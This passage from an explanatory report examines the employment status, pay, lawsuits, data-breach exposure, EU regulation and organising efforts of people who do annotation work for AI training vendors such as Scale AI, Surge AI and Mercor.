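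The status of some other experts is less clear because California exempts several licensed professions from the ABC test, including lawyers and accountants who are practising their profession, and doctors in some settings. It also exempts freelance writers, editors and translators who meet conditions such as being able to negotiate their own rates. Courts judge exempt workers by an older test that weighs many factors, most importantly control over the work, and companies have more room under it to argue that a worker is a contractor. A vendor might say that a lawyer who writes rubrics is practising law, and she could reply that she has no client and advises nobody. A copywriter who can only accept or decline a posted rate would have a good argument that the writers' exemption doesn't apply.

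The test for employee status varies by jurisdiction. Under US federal wage law, for example, it depends on whether a worker relies economically on the company or is in business for herself. The same engineer could therefore be an employee under California law and a contractor elsewhere.

### What employee status would change

| | Contractor | Employee in California |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | None | $16.90 an hour in 2026, and more in some cities |
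| Overtime | None | Extra pay after 8 hours a day or 40 a week, with exceptions for many professionals |
| Training and waiting | Whatever the contract provides | Pay for required training, and for waiting under the employer's control |
| Work expenses | Her own cost | The employer repays necessary ones |
| Notice | Whatever the contract provides | Generally none for one person, but often 60 days in a mass layoff |
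| Collective bargaining | No protected right | A federal right, which depends on a separate federal test |

Minimum pay matters most to people on low rates. AlgorithmWatch interviewed John, a British man about to start a PhD in literature, who joined Outlier at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. Counting the training, he earned at most $11.25 an hour, which was below the British minimum wage.

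California employers can't use high pay for some hours to make up for paying nothing for others. If an engineer earning $80 an hour, far above any minimum wage, spends eight unpaid hours on required training, an employer would owe her at least $135. Under federal law, generally only her average pay over the week has to meet the minimum wage, so she might be owed nothing.

Taxes could make a bigger difference to her. American contractors pay both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes. On $16,000 of annotation income, she would pay about $1,040 more as a contractor than as an employee, before an income-tax deduction that offsets part of the difference. This assumes her total income is below the Social Security tax ceiling. A vendor that had to pay the employer's share might lower her rate to recover the money.

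Employee status would not guarantee pay for every hour of waiting. The more a vendor restricts what people can do while they wait, the stronger their claim to be paid for that time. Mimi, the screenwriter who spent five weeks waiting for a project to start, could look after her child or apply for other jobs while she waited. She would have a weaker claim than someone whose manager tells her to stay at her desk because tasks will arrive within the hour.

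### The suits over pay and status

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that Scale recruited people by promising $25 to $40 an hour, then used software to reduce or refuse pay for work that exceeded its time limits. He also alleged that Scale took screenshots and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice.

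Scale denies liability for the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million after mediation. King & Siegel report that a court has given the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who did this work while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The settlement does not establish that Scale's annotators were employees. Individual payments may also be small. If 20,000 people shared the fund after a third went to legal fees and costs, they would get about $417 each.

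Another suit, from October 2024, alleged that Scale, Outlier and the staffing company HireArt dismissed more than 500 workers without the 60 days' notice the law required. In a separate suit, Outlier workers said they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support. According to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day*, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale in May 2025, on the day that a New York worker, Chloe Agape, sued the company over wages. Dropping the investigation doesn't mean the department found that Scale had followed the law.

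Surge AI faces similar claims. A proposed class action filed on 20 May 2025 accuses the company of deliberately misclassifying its annotators, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the plaintiff, says in *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action* that workers did unpaid training and had little or no control over their projects, pay or deadlines. No court seems to have ruled on these allegations.

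Mercor faces two lawsuits over contractor status. The first, filed in Santa Barbara County in October 2025, accuses Mercor and OpenAI of misclassifying AI trainers and requiring them to install monitoring software on their own computers without reimbursing their expenses. The second, which reached a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026, alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the Texas case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). No decision on the request appears to be public.

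### Why arbitration matters

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Many companies' contracts require workers to arbitrate claims individually, which makes small claims hard to pursue. Few engineers would go to arbitration alone over $135 of unpaid training, but 10,000 engineers with the same claim would together have $1.35 million at stake.

Even without arbitration, experts may find it harder than generalists to sue as a group. In a Californian suit by telehealth professionals, the law firm Reed Smith expects the company to argue that the professionals set their own schedules, ran their own practices and differed too much for a class action. A vendor could make the same argument about a group that includes both a surgeon with her own practice and a writer who relies on annotation for income. Such differences don't always prevent a settlement. Valnet,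 a publisher, agreed to pay $2 million to settle a Californian class action by freelancers who wrote or edited its content (Gendron, 2026, *California independent content creators who worked for Valnet could qualify to receive*).

Public authorities can take companies to court even when workers have signed arbitration agreements. When California and three of its cities sued Uber and Lyft, the companies tried to move the case into arbitration because their drivers had signed such agreements. An appeal court refused, according to the City of San Francisco. Law360's *Lyft To Pay $272.5M To Settle California Misclassification Suit* reports that Lyft agreed in 2026 to pay $272.5 million, which officials called the state's largest settlement of its kind. A similar public suit against an annotation vendor could help annotators whose contracts stop them from suing together.

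### The Mercor data breach

Mercor holds its experts' identity documents, recorded interviews and screenshots, so a security failure can harm them long after a project ends. In March 2026, attackers took over the account that published LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting programs to AI models, and released two versions containing code that stole passwords and access keys. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the versions were available for about 40 minutes.

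On 31 March, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion group trying to sell Mercor's data, claimed to have taken about four terabytes of it, including video interviews and passports.

*Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 22 April. One plaintiff, NaTivia Esson, said that over a year she sent Mercor a tax form with her personal details each time she got new work. Another suit alleges that more than 40,000 people were affected and that Mercor lacked basic protections such as encryption and a second login step. This suit also asks for credit monitoring and annual security audits, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data of more*.

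Some of the claims go beyond the breach. One suit alleges that Mercor's monitoring software captured bank details and privileged legal communications, and that Mercor supplied this data to AI companies for training. Another alleges that Mercor shared background checks with partners in violation of federal rules. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits". No court appears to have decided whether any of the claims are true.

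Some experts also lost work, at least for a time, because Meta paused its projects with Mercor after the breach. Compensation may be small. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a survey in which data-breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 typically paid $1 to $5 a person. At that rate, 40,000 people would receive at most $200,000 in total, about a tenth of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day. Passports and facial data could justify larger payments, but anything near $5 a person would give a vendor little financial reason to collect less personal data.

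### European complaints about monitoring

In October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against Scale AI over its Outlier platform. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* accuses the company of invasive tracking and of forcing people through biometric identity checks before they can earn money. The complaints also allege that Outlier left requests for personal data unanswered, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

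Scale rejected the accusations the next day and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. As of early November, regulators had not found any wrongdoing, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Much may depend on whether that agreement is valid consent, since European regulators have long doubted that workers can freely consent to monitoring if refusing means losing the work. Scale could still argue that it needs some checks to prevent fraud, but it would have to show that each one is necessary and proportionate.

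These complaints rely on the EU's general data protection law, which applies to contractors and employees alike. An expert in Vienna can therefore ask a vendor what it has recorded about her without first proving that she is an employee.

### Payment laws for freelancers

New York, Illinois and California have laws that protect contractors against late payment. All three require a written contract. The client must pay by the date in the contract or, if there is no date, within 30 days after the contractor finishes the work. An unpaid contractor can claim up to twice the amount owed.

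| State | In force | Value of work needed within about four months | Which experts it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | August 2024 | $800 | Most, but not licensed medical professionals |
| Illinois | July 2024 | $500 | Most freelancers, with an exception for construction |
| California | January 2025 | $250 | Listed professional services, including writing, editing and translation |

An expert paid $80 an hour reaches New York's $800 threshold after ten hours, but her occupation could be a bigger obstacle. The New York law excludes licensed medical professionals, apparently even when they are hired to annotate. It excludes lawyers only when the contract is for legal practice, so a lawyer who writes rubrics is probably covered. In California, a copywriter has a good claim to protection, but an engineer or a chemist may not fit any of the services the law lists.

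The laws also let the vendor set a late payment date, as long as the contract states it. They don't determine whether a reviewer was right to reject a task. Once an expert has started work, they prohibit the client from making her accept less than the agreed amount in return for prompt payment. But a vendor can close one project and offer the next at a lower rate, as Mercor did with its Musen and Nova projects.

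### The EU directive and the international standard

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers online work as well as driving and delivery. It should apply to an expert who works in the EU, even for an American vendor, if the vendor organises her work and uses automated systems to monitor her or make decisions about her.

If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone, the directive presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. National law determines which facts count. Several other protections cover contractors as well as employees. Platforms must explain their automated monitoring and the systems that affect pay or access to tasks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

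These rules would have helped someone like circe's friend R, whom Outlier removed without an explanation or an appeal. Outlier would have had to give a reason that he could dispute, though the rules would not have guaranteed his return.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, and individuals generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. An annotator in a country that missed the deadline may therefore have to wait for the national law before using the new rights against a vendor.

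The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, has been preparing a global standard on platform work. In 2025 its member states decided to aim for a binding convention with non-binding guidance, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and normally takes effect a year after the first two ratify it. Any convention adopted in June 2026 could therefore not be in force yet, and an annotator would usually still need a national law to enforce it.

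### Would employee status reduce flexibility or openings?

Scale AI presents Outlier as flexible work. Its *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025) gives the example of Scott O'Neil, who works in plumbing sales and uses his web development background to train AI. People like him may have little use for employee benefits and might lose the work if it came with fixed shifts. The Uber study described earlier found that less flexible arrangements would eliminate more than half of the benefit drivers got from the work.

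The law doesn't require employees to work fixed shifts, so an employer can let them choose their hours and pay them for the time they work. Employers often set schedules because each employee adds costs that are easier to justify for someone who works regular hours. A vendor that employed its annotators might also set schedules, or stop hiring people who want only two hours a week.

Some companies have changed how they treat gig workers. Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees* reports that one staffing company agreed to treat all its California workers as employees. The San Francisco City Attorney separately announced that workers at the staffing app GigSmart would get overtime pay and sick leave. Handy, an app for booking home services, kept its workers as contractors but now lets them set their own hourly rates, negotiate with customers and turn down jobs without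 a penalty, according to the San Francisco District Attorney.

Expert annotators could benefit from either approach. Handy's approach would let a tax lawyer set her own price and speak to the client, but vendors would have to give up much of their control over pay and information.

There is some evidence that strict rules cause people to lose work. In 2019, California wrote the ABC test into a broad law. At first, the law limited how often a freelance writer could contribute to one publication without becoming an employee. Shortly before it took effect in January 2020, Vox Media ended its contracts with about 200 freelancers who wrote for its Californian sports sites. The state later removed the limit. Economists at the Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, estimated that the law reduced self-employment in affected occupations by about 10% and total employment in them by about 4%.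 The law's effect is hard to isolate because the pandemic began within weeks of it taking effect.

Fewer openings might be less harmful in annotation than in other work, because vendors often recruit more people than they can keep busy. If a vendor trains 1,000 contractors for five unpaid hours each and the client then cancels, the vendor owes them nothing. If they were employees, it would owe them $84,500 at California's minimum wage. A vendor facing that bill would probably train fewer people. Some would lose a chance of work, but those it trained would be less likely to have wasted their time.

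The case for employee status is strongest for people who depend on annotation for their income, especially generalists whose pay falls below the minimum wage once they count unpaid hours. A hospital doctor who annotates on Sundays has less to gain from it. She might prefer paid training and a fair appeals process, which a contract could provide without making her an employee.

### Annotators who organise

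Annotators have few chances to meet. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies data work, told AlgorithmWatch that even Uber drivers and couriers "meet on the streets", while data workers may know each other only from Facebook groups. A vendor can also close the one place where they talk, as Mercor did when it locked Musen's annotators out of Slack.

Some of the clearest gains have come from people who were already employees. In January 2023, raters who checked Google's search results for a subsidiary of Appen won a raise from about $10 to at least $14 an hour after campaigning with the Alphabet Workers Union. Appen dismissed six raters later that year and took them back after the union complained to the federal labour board. American labour law protects employees who protest together about pay, even without a recognised union, but it doesn't give independent contractors the same protection.

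Contractors who act together may risk breaking competition law. The Musen annotators who considered boycotting the $16 project were, in legal terms, separate businesses discussing a refusal to sell below a certain price. A US federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that jockeys who worked as contractors could jointly refuse to race in a dispute over pay, so annotators might have a defence, but nobody seems to have tested it for them. By contrast, the EU's 2022 guidelines allow self-employed people who work through platforms to bargain collectively over their conditions.

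Annotators have also formed groups that don't bargain with employers. Turkopticon, which is run by volunteers, lets Mechanical Turk workers compare clients, and Kenyan data workers founded the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better pay and contracts. These groups mainly represent generalists. No union appears to have negotiated a contract for freelance expert annotators, who are spread across many professions and often expect to leave the work within months.

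The Platform Work Directive could make organising easier in Europe. It requires platforms to let the people who work through them contact each other privately, and to let workers' representatives contact them too. Annotators whose pay had been cut could then ask colleagues whether the vendor had done the same to them, without first having to find those colleagues on Reddit.
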